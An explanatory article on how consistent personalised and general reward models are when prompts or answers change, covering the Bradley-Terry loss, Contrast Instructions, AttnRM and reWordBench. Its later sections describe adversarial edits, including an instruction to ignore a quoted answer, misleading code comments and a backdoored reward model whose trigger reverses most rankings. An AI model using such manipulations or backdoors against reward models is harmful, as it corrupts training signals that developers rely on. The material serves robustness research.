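# Consistency of personalised reward models when the context changes

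## What a reward model scores, and what it means for it to be consistent

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which they shape a language model's behaviour, and sometimes while the finished model is writing. An ordinary reward model pools many people's choices between answers and gives an answer the same score for every user. A personalised reward model also takes information about one user, most often that user's past choices, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another.

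Users change the context when they add a greeting, rephrase a question, continue an earlier conversation, or mention that they are driving. A personalised reward model is consistent if its scores keep matching the user's preferences through such changes. Some changes should alter the ranking of two answers, while others should not. Checking consistency takes some care because the data that reward models usually learn from only partly determine the scores.

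### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, one that somebody chose (y⁺) and one that they rejected (y⁻). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting them. A language model that has already had some fine-tuning writes both answers, and a human labeller picks one.

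To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through strengths: every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is that item's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the chance of choosing y₁ over y₂ becomes

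P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference inside σ is the margin, the score of one answer minus the score of the other in the same context. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives about 0.88. In practice r is a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

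loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A pair with margin 0 adds about 0.69 to the average loss and a pair with margin 2 adds about 0.13, so training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

This loss ignores who made each choice. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one group of users who like detailed answers and another who like concise ones. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to both groups averages their preferences and treats the two answers as equally good, which matches neither group's preference. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of users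 every time, and mixing the two in proportion fails everyone about half the time.

Personalising the reward model means letting the score depend on some information z about the user, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y | z):

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺ | z) − r(x, y⁻ | z)).

Nothing else in the loss changes. The data need one extra item, a label that shows which pairs came from the same person.

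### Four ways to supply z

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts personalisation methods into those that adapt parameters, those that compute an embedding and those that put the user's history into the prompt. Written summaries of the user also go into the prompt, but they are worth treating separately because a person can read and correct them.

**User-specific parameters.** The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues scores an answer as a weighted sum of features. The model learns the features from many raters and uses them for everyone, but each user has their own weights. Adding a new user means fitting only their weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression and works with little data. Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of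 adverbs. Ten ranked examples per user were enough to predict around 70% of their choices, and with 30 the model adapted well. The test favoured the model, since the simulated tastes were also weighted sums of features. Several other methods also assume that a small number of hidden dimensions can describe the differences between users, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) groups them on that basis.

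Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar and colleagues, represents a user as an embedding. An encoder network turns a few of the user's past preference pairs into a probability distribution over vectors, and the reward model takes a vector from this distribution as input, along with the prompt and the answer. A penalty during training keeps the distribution close to a standard normal distribution. Its spread measures how uncertain the model is about the user, and Poddar and colleagues use this to decide what to ask next. A single vector may lose the finer detail of the user's taste.

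A developer can put the user's **past choices in the prompt** by pasting their earlier pairs, labelled as chosen and rejected, before the new question. The model needs no retraining for a new user, which probably explains why the approach is so common. However, the reward model may not use the labels properly. Wang and colleagues found that swapping them changed only 14.05% of initially correct predictions on average. Barreto and colleagues gave two general language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten past choices from each simulated user, and both predicted new choices at about chance level. But these models were answering a question about a user and had not been trained as personalised reward models.

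In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess why a user made each past choice. They keep the reasoning that helps to predict the user's other choices and turn it into a short written summary of the user, called a persona. The persona goes into the prompt with a few of the most informative past pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, accuracy on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, rose from about 54% to about 62%, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. On PRISM, a larger collection of conversations from around the world, it rose from about 53% to 55%. These figures look low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept the pairs on which automatic judges disagreed most.

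### Kinds of context, and two ways to get them wrong

The context is everything a score may depend on besides the answer. Splitting it into parts is useful because each part can change on its own, either harmlessly or in a way that matters. The examples in this table are invented.

| Part of the context | A change that gives no reason to re-rank | A change that does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | A greeting in front of the question | "Briefly" becomes "in full detail" |
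| Earlier turns | Small talk before the question | The user complains that the last answer was too short |
| The user's history | The same past choices in another order | The same past pairs with chosen and rejected swapped |
| The stated situation | The user mentions the colour of their car | The user mentions that they are driving it |

The driving case resembles an example in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which a user wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual settings. The paper's reward model generates a new persona and new scoring criteria for each situation, because a fixed summary such as "likes short answers" would be wrong for this user in casual settings.

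The table implies two kinds of error. An **unwarranted change** occurs when the ranking of two answers changes although the change of context gives no reason for it. A **missed change** occurs when the ranking stays the same although the change of context should reverse it. The reversal rate measures unwarranted changes. It is the share of initially correct rankings that change after an edit that should not affect them, so lower is better. The flip rate is the share of initially correct rankings that change when the user's past choices are reversed, which also reverses the right answer, so higher is better.

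Experimenters have to decide which changes in context justify reversing a preference. This is easy for a greeting but harder for a rewording, because a more formal question may hint that the user wants a more formal answer. An experimenter who counts every reversal after a rewording as an error assumes there is no such hint.

Stability alone is a poor measure of consistency, because a reward model whose rankings never changed with the context would have a reversal rate of zero but miss every change that mattered. This can happen by accident. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained VPL on data with varied prompts and several types of user, and found that the embeddings of all the types merged into one cluster. They attribute this to feedback being noisy and hard to compress, while the reward model can use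 the whole prompt and answer to reduce the loss without the embedding.

They also built an imaginary opposite for each user by swapping chosen and rejected in every past pair. When the embedding had collapsed, the encoder's outputs for the user and the opposite were nearly identical, whereas without collapse the average embedding changed sign. On the same simple dataset about pets, the embedding collapsed in Llama-3.1-8B but not in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. After a collapse, r(x, y | z) is in effect r(x, y) again, so the model is perfectly consistent across users but applies the majority's scores even to those whose taste differs.

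### What the loss leaves open

Both errors concern rankings, and there is a good reason not to define them by the scores themselves. Take any reward model r and add to every score some amount c(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two answers to the same prompt, the margin is now

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

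The added amount cancels in the margin between the two answers' scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these margins, so r and r′ have exactly the same loss, choice probabilities and rankings, and no number of ordinary preference pairs can favour one over the other. In a personalised reward model, the added amount can also depend on the user information z, or on anything else in the context, because these are the same for both answers.

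Raw scores can therefore drift from prompt to prompt for no reason that has to do with preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent ones also lead to the same best policy in the standard form of reinforcement learning. (A policy here is just the language model that does the writing.)

The free offset does cause trouble when someone compares or combines raw scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. If each model has a different c(x), the median is meaningless. The paper therefore adds a small penalty to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't have this problem, because a rating fixes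 the level of the score as well as the difference between scores.

The offset can matter when scores are compared across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six general reward models to pick the best 30% from a pool of answers to 378 different prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of some separately written answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the offset can carry useful information even though the pairwise loss doesn't determine it. It has no effect on the choice among answers to one prompt from one user.

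Poddar and colleagues point out that binary choices carry no information about the scale of rewards, so the learned scale can differ widely between users. A margin of 0.8 for one person and 0.4 for another therefore doesn't show that the first cares twice as much. Comparing margins for the same user in two contexts is safer, and comparing only their signs is safer still.

### A worked example

Suppose a user tends to like short answers, and a personalised reward model scores a short and a long answer to the same question. The scores are made up.

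| Prompt | Short answer | Long answer | Margin | Probability of choosing the short one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| With an irrelevant greeting | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Reworded | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The greeting raises both raw scores by 3, but the margin and the probability stay the same. The loss does not constrain an offset shared by both scores, so this increase is not a meaningful change.

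The rewording moves the scores much less, by 0.3 and 0.7, but in opposite directions, so the long answer now scores higher. Whether this reversal is warranted depends on what the new wording asks for, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If it asks for the same thing as before, the reversal is an unwarranted change. If it asks for a thorough explanation, the reversal may be right, and a margin that stayed at 0.8 would have been a missed change.

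Neither definition covers a margin that shrinks without reversing the ranking. If the rewording had cut the margin from 0.8 to 0.1, the short answer would still rank first. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the score.

### From scores to text

**Reinforcement learning fine-tuning** adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a number β sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact optimum of this trade-off. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one,

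π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Divide this formula for one answer by the same formula for another, and Z(x) cancels, as does any offset c(x):

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp(margin / β).

Training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(margin / β). With β = 0.5 and the numbers from the example, the factor is exp(1.6), about 4.95, for the original prompt, and the greeting doesn't change it. For the reworded prompt, the factor is exp(−0.4), about 0.67. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model would write the short one 83% of the time (counting only these two) before the rewording and 40% after it. A smaller β widens the gap between the factors, which are about 2,981 and 0.14 at β = 0.1.

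The shrunken margin of 0.1 gives a factor of only 1.22 at β = 0.5, so most of the push towards short answers is gone even though the ranking hasn't changed.

The formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates. Rewording a prompt can also shift the starting model's own probabilities, which may weaken or strengthen the effect. With a personalised reward model, the language model also needs some access to z, or it can't write differently for different users. Poddar and colleagues provide this by training a policy that takes the user's vector as an input.

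**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. One can therefore compute margins from this reward and test them like those from a separate reward model.

**Best-of-N sampling** draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Barreto and colleagues used their reward-feature model this way with up to 40 candidates per prompt, and its advantage over a non-personalised reward model grew with the number of candidates. Only the order of the scores matters. If the two answers in the example were the only candidates, best-of-N would return the short answer whether the margin was 0.1 or 0.8, and the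 long one if the margin was −0.2.

**Reward-guided decoding** chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word) by the language model's probability plus a weighted reward, without any retraining. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished answers, although its training pairs usually contain complete ones. This is one reason why accuracy on held-out pairs may not predict the quality of the generated text, and the link between the two is in fact weak.

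**Activation steering** adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations to bring out a trait such as brevity or warmth. It needs no score while the model writes, so there is no margin to inspect, and a consistency test has to use the generated text.

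## Similar prompts that need different answers

The simplest way to test whether a reward model misses a change in context is to use two prompts that look alike but need different answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built such a test from existing preference data. They then checked whether reward models that do better on it also lead to better text when used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their reward models were all general rather than personalised, so the right answer depends only on the prompt.

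### Contrast Instructions

Each example in the Contrast Instructions benchmark consists of two prompts and the answer that people preferred for each. In one example, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the second asks for those in additive models. The answer to the first is "cyan, magenta and yellow" and the answer to the second is "red, green and blue", and each would be wrong for the other prompt.

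The prompts come from four datasets of StackExchange questions (from a network of question-and-answer sites), machine translation, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. To find prompts that look alike, Shen and colleagues used a model that turns each sentence into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, because less similar prompts have too little in common to make a hard test and more similar ones may be requests for the same thing.

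Call the two prompts A and B and their answers a and b. The benchmark has two measures:

- **Response consistency** is the share of examples in which r(A, a) > r(A, b). The prompt stays the same and the answers differ.
- **Instruction consistency** is the share of examples in which r(A, a) > r(B, a). The answer stays the same and the prompts differ.

In the colour example, response consistency requires the reward model to score "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher than "red, green and blue" after the subtractive prompt. Instruction consistency requires it to score "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher after the subtractive prompt than after the additive one.

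Response consistency is ranking accuracy on unusually hard pairs. The wrong answer in each pair is a good answer to another question, so a reward model can't identify it by fluency or general quality. A model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would be right about half the time.

### Results close to chance

Shen and colleagues tested reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Averaged over the four datasets, response consistency was 53.6% and instruction consistency was 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 82.8% and 81.7% respectively. The reward models correctly ranked 75.6% of ordinary held-out pairs from the same datasets.

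The gap between 75.6% and 53.6% probably comes from the training data. In an ordinary preference pair, both answers are usually on topic, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning what good answers look like in general. It rarely needs to check whether an answer fits this prompt and not a similar one.

The human figures are rough, because they are majority votes of three annotators, all authors on the paper, on 100 randomly chosen examples. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark, since nobody checked by hand that each pair of prompts needs different answers. In one example, both tweets report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in the 2013 NFL draft, and the paraphrase of one is almost acceptable for the other. A reward model that ranks the "wrong" paraphrase first here has made only a trivial mistake. But people worked with the same flawed examples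 and still scored about 30 points higher.

Reward models newer than LLaMA-7B do better on this kind of problem but haven't solved it. *RMGAP* (2026) starts from four answers that differ in style and writes a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model, averaged about 70%, while the weakest results were around 54%. These percentages aren't comparable with those on Contrast Instructions, because the tasks differ. *RMGAP* is closer to personalisation, because its answers differ in how they suit a reader rather than in which facts are right.

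### A problem with instruction consistency

The two near-chance results don't deserve equal weight. Instruction consistency compares raw scores across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an offset for each prompt undetermined. Suppose a reward model gives the colour answers these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
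| Subtractive | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The right answer ranks first after both prompts, so response consistency is perfect. But "cyan, magenta and yellow" scores 2.6 after the wrong prompt and 2.0 after the right one, which counts as a failure of instruction consistency. Subtracting 2 from both scores in the additive row makes them 0.6 and 2.0, which removes the failure without changing any margin.

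Correct rankings do guarantee something about instruction consistency. Add up the margins of the right answers after the two prompts and rearrange the terms:

[r(A, a) − r(A, b)] + [r(B, b) − r(B, a)] = [r(A, a) − r(B, a)] + [r(B, b) − r(A, b)].

If both rankings are correct, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too, but the other can be negative. A reward model with perfect response consistency could therefore have an instruction consistency of only 50% if the test covers both answers in every example.

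So the 49.4% is weak evidence about whether the reward models had learned the right preferences. The 53.6% is better evidence because it comes from comparisons within one prompt. Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be the lower of the two, since the model is never trained to rank prompts. The sum above would be a fairer test than instruction consistency because every offset cancels in it.

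### Making the reward models more consistent

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that don't use the benchmark's format. **ConvexDA** changes the training data. For each preference pair, a program makes five variants by replacing words in the answers with synonyms. It places the variants on a two-dimensional map of their meanings, picks one at a corner of the group, and substitutes it for the original pair, so the amount of training data stays the same.

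**RewardFusion** works at the scoring stage. It finds training examples that are almost identical to the new prompt and answer (similarity above 0.95), then averages their scores with the new pair's score, weighted by similarity.

A third approach was to train the reward model on additional examples in the Contrast Instructions format, made from the training portions of the same datasets.

| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary ranking accuracy |
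|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% | 75.8% |
| RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on contrast examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

The two remedies together add less than 5 points on either measure. This isn't surprising, because neither trains the reward model to tell similar prompts apart. ConvexDA rewords only the answers, and RewardFusion averages scores from the same reward model.

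Training on contrast examples helps much more, but Shen and colleagues call this gain "large (but unfair)" because the training examples had the same format as the test. The reward model still scored almost 19 points below people on both measures.

Response consistency rose by more than 10 points, while ordinary ranking accuracy rose by 1 point. A developer who chose reward models only by their ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore consider the two models nearly equal.

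### Training a language model with each

To find out whether the difference reaches the finished text, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on StackExchange and then trained it further by reinforcement learning, once with the standard reward model and once with the contrast-trained one. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model. (An appendix to the 2023 version names ConvexDA as the second reward model. The conference version, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), corrects this.)

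Human raters compared the two models' answers to 500 StackExchange questions. They preferred the contrast-trained model's answer in 42.2% of cases and the standard model's in 31.1%, and were unsure in the other 26.7%. They also judged each answer separately. GPT-4 graded both models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of difficult single-turn and multi-turn tasks.

| Measure | Standard reward model | Contrast-trained reward model |
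|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters accepted | 44% | 52% |
| Answers that raters rejected | 26% | 28% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

Raters judged whether each answer was useful, relevant and factual, and it scored 0% for no, 50% for partly or unsure and 100% for yes. Only usefulness clearly improved (paired t-test, p < 0.01). The share of accepted answers rose by 8 percentage points, but the share of rejected answers also rose slightly because raters were unsure less often.

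Shen and colleagues noticed that answers from the standard run tended to become less useful as they went on. One user asked whether "lemonade" is countable and whether it is correct to ask for "a lemonade". The standard run's answer began with a firm claim that the word is uncountable and can't refer to a single glass, but ended by recommending "a lemonade" in a restaurant. The other model's answer, a few sentences long, was that the word is usually uncountable but can also mean a glass of lemonade.

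### Whether consistency made the difference

The paper concludes that inconsistency in the reward model carries over to the language model. The experiment is compatible with this but does not rule out other explanations.

Better instruction consistency can't explain much of the gain. Prompt offsets don't affect the best policy, so if the reward model improved the text, it did so by changing the margins between responses to the same prompt. Those margins did change, since on StackExchange alone, response consistency rose from 50.1% to 60.9% and ordinary ranking accuracy rose from 67.3% to 67.9%.

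Relevance stayed at 92%, though it might have improved if the new margins had taught the language model to answer the exact question. But relevance here meant being on topic, and it started at 92.4%, which left little room for improvement. An answer can also stay on topic but stray from what the user wants to know, and raters would probably find it less useful. This explanation would fit the lemonade example, but the experiment didn't test it.

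The contrast examples were also extra training data, so some of the benefit might have come from more training of any kind. Training a third reward model with the same number of additional ordinary pairs would have shown how much. It would also have helped to train a language model with the ConvexDA and RewardFusion scores, which were somewhat more consistent even without training on the benchmark's format.

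Finally, the comparison involves only one language model from each reward model. The t-test accounts for variation between questions, but reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated with the same reward model. Separating this variation from the effect of consistency would require several runs with each reward model. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that one reward model with contrast training produced a more useful language model than one without it, at almost the same ordinary accuracy.

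### How much of the context counts

Contrast Instructions measures how often a reward model fails, but not why. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models rely mostly on the answer and overlook the parts of the conversation that determine whether the answer is good. They trained a general reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They then checked in several ways whether the model overlooked those parts of the conversation.

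At each position, a language model combines information from earlier positions, weighted by attention. The reward model produces its score at the final position, where the whole context received between about 5% and 22% of the attention, depending on the layer. Most of the rest went to the special markers at the start and end of the text. This is limited evidence that the model neglects the context, because language models in general put a lot of attention on such markers, and the positions near the end already contain information from the context, gathered in earlier layers.

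Dou and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of the context, starting from the beginning of the conversation. Deleting 90% of it lowered ranking accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%, while deleting 97% lowered it to 61.8%. They take this as a sign that the reward model had learned a shortcut. But the user's latest message comes last, so it would often have survived most of the cuts, and their own analysis found that the relevant information tends to be near the end.

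Deleting a context also differs from contradicting it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models for mathematics, which learn from correct and incorrect solutions rather than from people's preferences. On four mathematics benchmarks, a language model solved an average of 64.4% of the problems without a reward model. Choosing the best of 16 solutions by reward raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the question was removed from the reward model's input. Yet changing the numbers in the question moved the scores much more than removing the question did. The question evidently affected the scores when it conflicted with the solution, so a small loss of accuracy after deletion doesn't prove that the context has no influence.

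**Edited conversations.** Dou and colleagues also changed contexts so that a good answer no longer fitted. In one conversation, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and an answer about meal preparation and balanced nutrition gets a reward of 3.06. In the edited version, the user wants to reduce their environmental impact, and the same answer still gets 2.91. This compares raw scores across prompts, which has the same weakness as instruction consistency, so the small drop doesn't establish that the model missed the change. Showing that would require adding a second answer that suits the new question and checking which of the two scores higher.

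**Reversed preferences.** One of their tests does compare two answers in the same context. It uses RPR, a dataset in which one scenario makes the first answer better and another makes the second better. When the scenario changed, the reward model failed to adjust its ranking in 81% of cases. This is their best evidence, although the model's training data, HH-RLHF, contains ordinary conversations and probably few stated scenarios.

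If reward models do neglect the earlier parts of a prompt, personalised ones that are given the user's past choices before the question may neglect those choices. This would fit the weak response to swapped labels that Wang and colleagues found. But the HH-RLHF reward model was given no user history, so the connection is a guess.

### AttnRM

To make a reward model take more notice of the context, Dou and colleagues changed its training. Their method, AttnRM, splits each long context into ten parts of equal length. GPT-4o reads the conversation and both answers and decides which parts matter for judging them. The training loss then becomes

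loss = Bradley-Terry loss − 0.5 × strength + 0.2 × unevenness.

Strength is the average attention on the relevant parts, and unevenness is how much the attention varies between the tokens in those parts. Without the unevenness term, the reward model could satisfy the strength term by concentrating on a few tokens that happen to be useful in the training data. GPT-4o is needed only for training, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than before.

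On four test sets unlike the training data, average ranking accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The effect on text was larger. Dou and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning with AttnRM and with a standard reward model, and GPT-4o compared their answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts:

| Task | AttnRM better | Tie | Standard better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36% | 44% | 20% |
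| Helpfulness | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summarisation | 62% | 9% | 29% |

The lead is clearest in summarisation, where judging an answer requires the text it summarises. With 100 prompts, the leads in the two dialogue tasks are only a little larger than chance might produce, and no human checked GPT-4o's verdicts in these comparisons.

Choosing the relevant parts of the context helped only slightly. On unfamiliar prompts, AttnRM won 65.1% of non-tied comparisons when GPT-4o chose which parts received extra attention, and 62.8% when the whole context received it. Putting too much weight on the strength term left too little attention on the answer, which made the reward model worse than the standard one.

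A reward model can pay more attention to the context without using it better. In the diet example, AttnRM lowered the score of the unsuitable answer from 2.89 to 1.57, which is a change in the right direction. In another example, a user who needs a computer for office work gets a list of gaming laptops. When the user's last message no longer mentioned office work, the standard reward model raised its score for this list from 1.52 to 2.36, while AttnRM's score hardly moved, from 1.37 to 1.41. But these are again raw scores, from two hand-picked conversations. Dou and colleagues report the 81% failure rate on reversed preferences only for the standard reward model, so it is unclear whether AttnRM would have missed fewer of them.

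## Rewordings that should change nothing

Contrast Instructions tests whether a reward model prefers a different answer when a similar prompt calls for one. The reverse test rewords the prompt or the answers without changing their meaning, so a reward model that reverses its ranking is probably making a mistake. The experiments below all use general reward models, for which such mistakes are easier to identify. A paraphrase can change the tone of an answer, which may give a user who cares about tone good reason to re-rank two answers, but it preserves most of what a general reward model should reward.

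### Editing a standard test

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, and edited them in 28 ways. The edits fall into these groups:

- **Controlled edits** follow a fixed template. One puts spaces around punctuation marks, and another appends a made-up Twitter handle.
- **Naturalistic edits** imitate the noise in real inputs, such as typos, speech recognition errors and paraphrases (written by the language model Llama-3-70B). "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea".
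- **Domain-specific edits** apply only to code, mathematics or safety. In the mathematics problems, the correct and incorrect solutions always present the final answer in different formats, and one edit swaps these formats.

Ideally the scores would barely change, but Wu and colleagues mainly check whether the better answer still ranks first. Adding stray quotation marks to both answers makes both slightly worse, so lower scores would be reasonable but a reversed ranking would not. Changing the prompt could also shift both scores by the same undetermined amount, which wouldn't affect their ranking.

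They tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven output a score, and the other three are language models that read both answers and pick one. These are some of the larger losses in ranking accuracy:

| Edit | Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 75% |
| Swapped formats in mathematics | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
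| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| The better answer quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Prompt in a simple letter cipher | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Misleading comments in code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |

The bottom rows are weak evidence about ordinary conversation, since few people write in cipher. Some of these edits may also give the model a reason to change its ranking. An instruction to ignore a text could suggest that the user doesn't want to see it repeated, and the misleading comments criticise only the correct code. When both programs carried the same critical comment, GRM-Llama3.2-3B's accuracy fell only to 90%.

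Typos and missing words did less damage than paraphrasing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91% to 87% when about 30% of words had keyboard typos, and to 89% when one word was missing from the prompt and from each answer. The 16-point loss after paraphrasing is therefore more worrying, although Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, and some may have changed which answer was better.

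A loss of accuracy also understates how many rankings changed, because some go from wrong to right. Let a be the accuracy before the edit and b the accuracy after it. If a share R of all pairs goes from right to wrong and a share F from wrong to right, then b = a − R + F, and

reversal rate = R / a = (a − b + F) / a ≥ (a − b) / a.

The reversal rate for the paraphrases is at least 16/91, or about 18%. QRM-Llama3.1-8B became more accurate after several kinds of typo, but that doesn't mean its rankings were stable.

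### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained one on human ratings of single answers and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently:

loss = average of (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer y, and α is 10. Both scores in the penalty use the same prompt, so the penalty acts only on differences between answers. Paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early trials. For comparison, they trained another model that treated each paraphrase as an ordinary extra example with the original's rating. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the edits.

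| RewardBench category | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

In Chat Hard, where the answers differ more subtly, the penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy after the edits. But more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy before the edits, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy after them rose by only 3.6. In Safety, the standard model is more accurate both before and after the edits. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting inflates accuracy on the original pairs, which makes accuracy on the edited pairs the better guide. The penalty raises accuracy on the edited pairs by 3 to 4 points everywhere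 except in Safety.

The penalty helped with edits that look nothing like paraphrases, including the instruction to ignore a quoted answer. Oddly, it hardly helped with paraphrases in Chat Hard, where the loss fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

Wu and colleagues then used the standard and the penalised reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and also fine-tuned a language model on answers chosen this way. Llama-3-70B rated the result of the penalised reward model as better in up to 59% of cases, even though that reward model was less accurate on unedited pairs. Because language models tend to rate longer answers higher, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with answers of almost equal length. The penalised reward model still won 58% and 57% of best-of-64 comparisons on two sets of prompts, but only 52% after fine-tuning. With 100 to 250 comparisons in each case, 52% is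 no evidence of an advantage.

### Searching for edits that reverse a ranking

Wu and colleagues designed their edits without looking at how any particular reward model responded. A 2026 study of preference instability instead searched for edits that reverse a given model's ranking. It covered four general reward models and two sources of pairs, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some edits paraphrased the answers and others attached misleading remarks about their quality. These are the reversal rates:

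| Reward model | HH-RLHF, paraphrases | HH-RLHF, remarks | TruthfulQA, paraphrases | TruthfulQA, remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

Poisoned-Reward-7B also has a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, learned from deliberately corrupted training data. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the model's correct rankings on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The other reward models had no backdoor to test.

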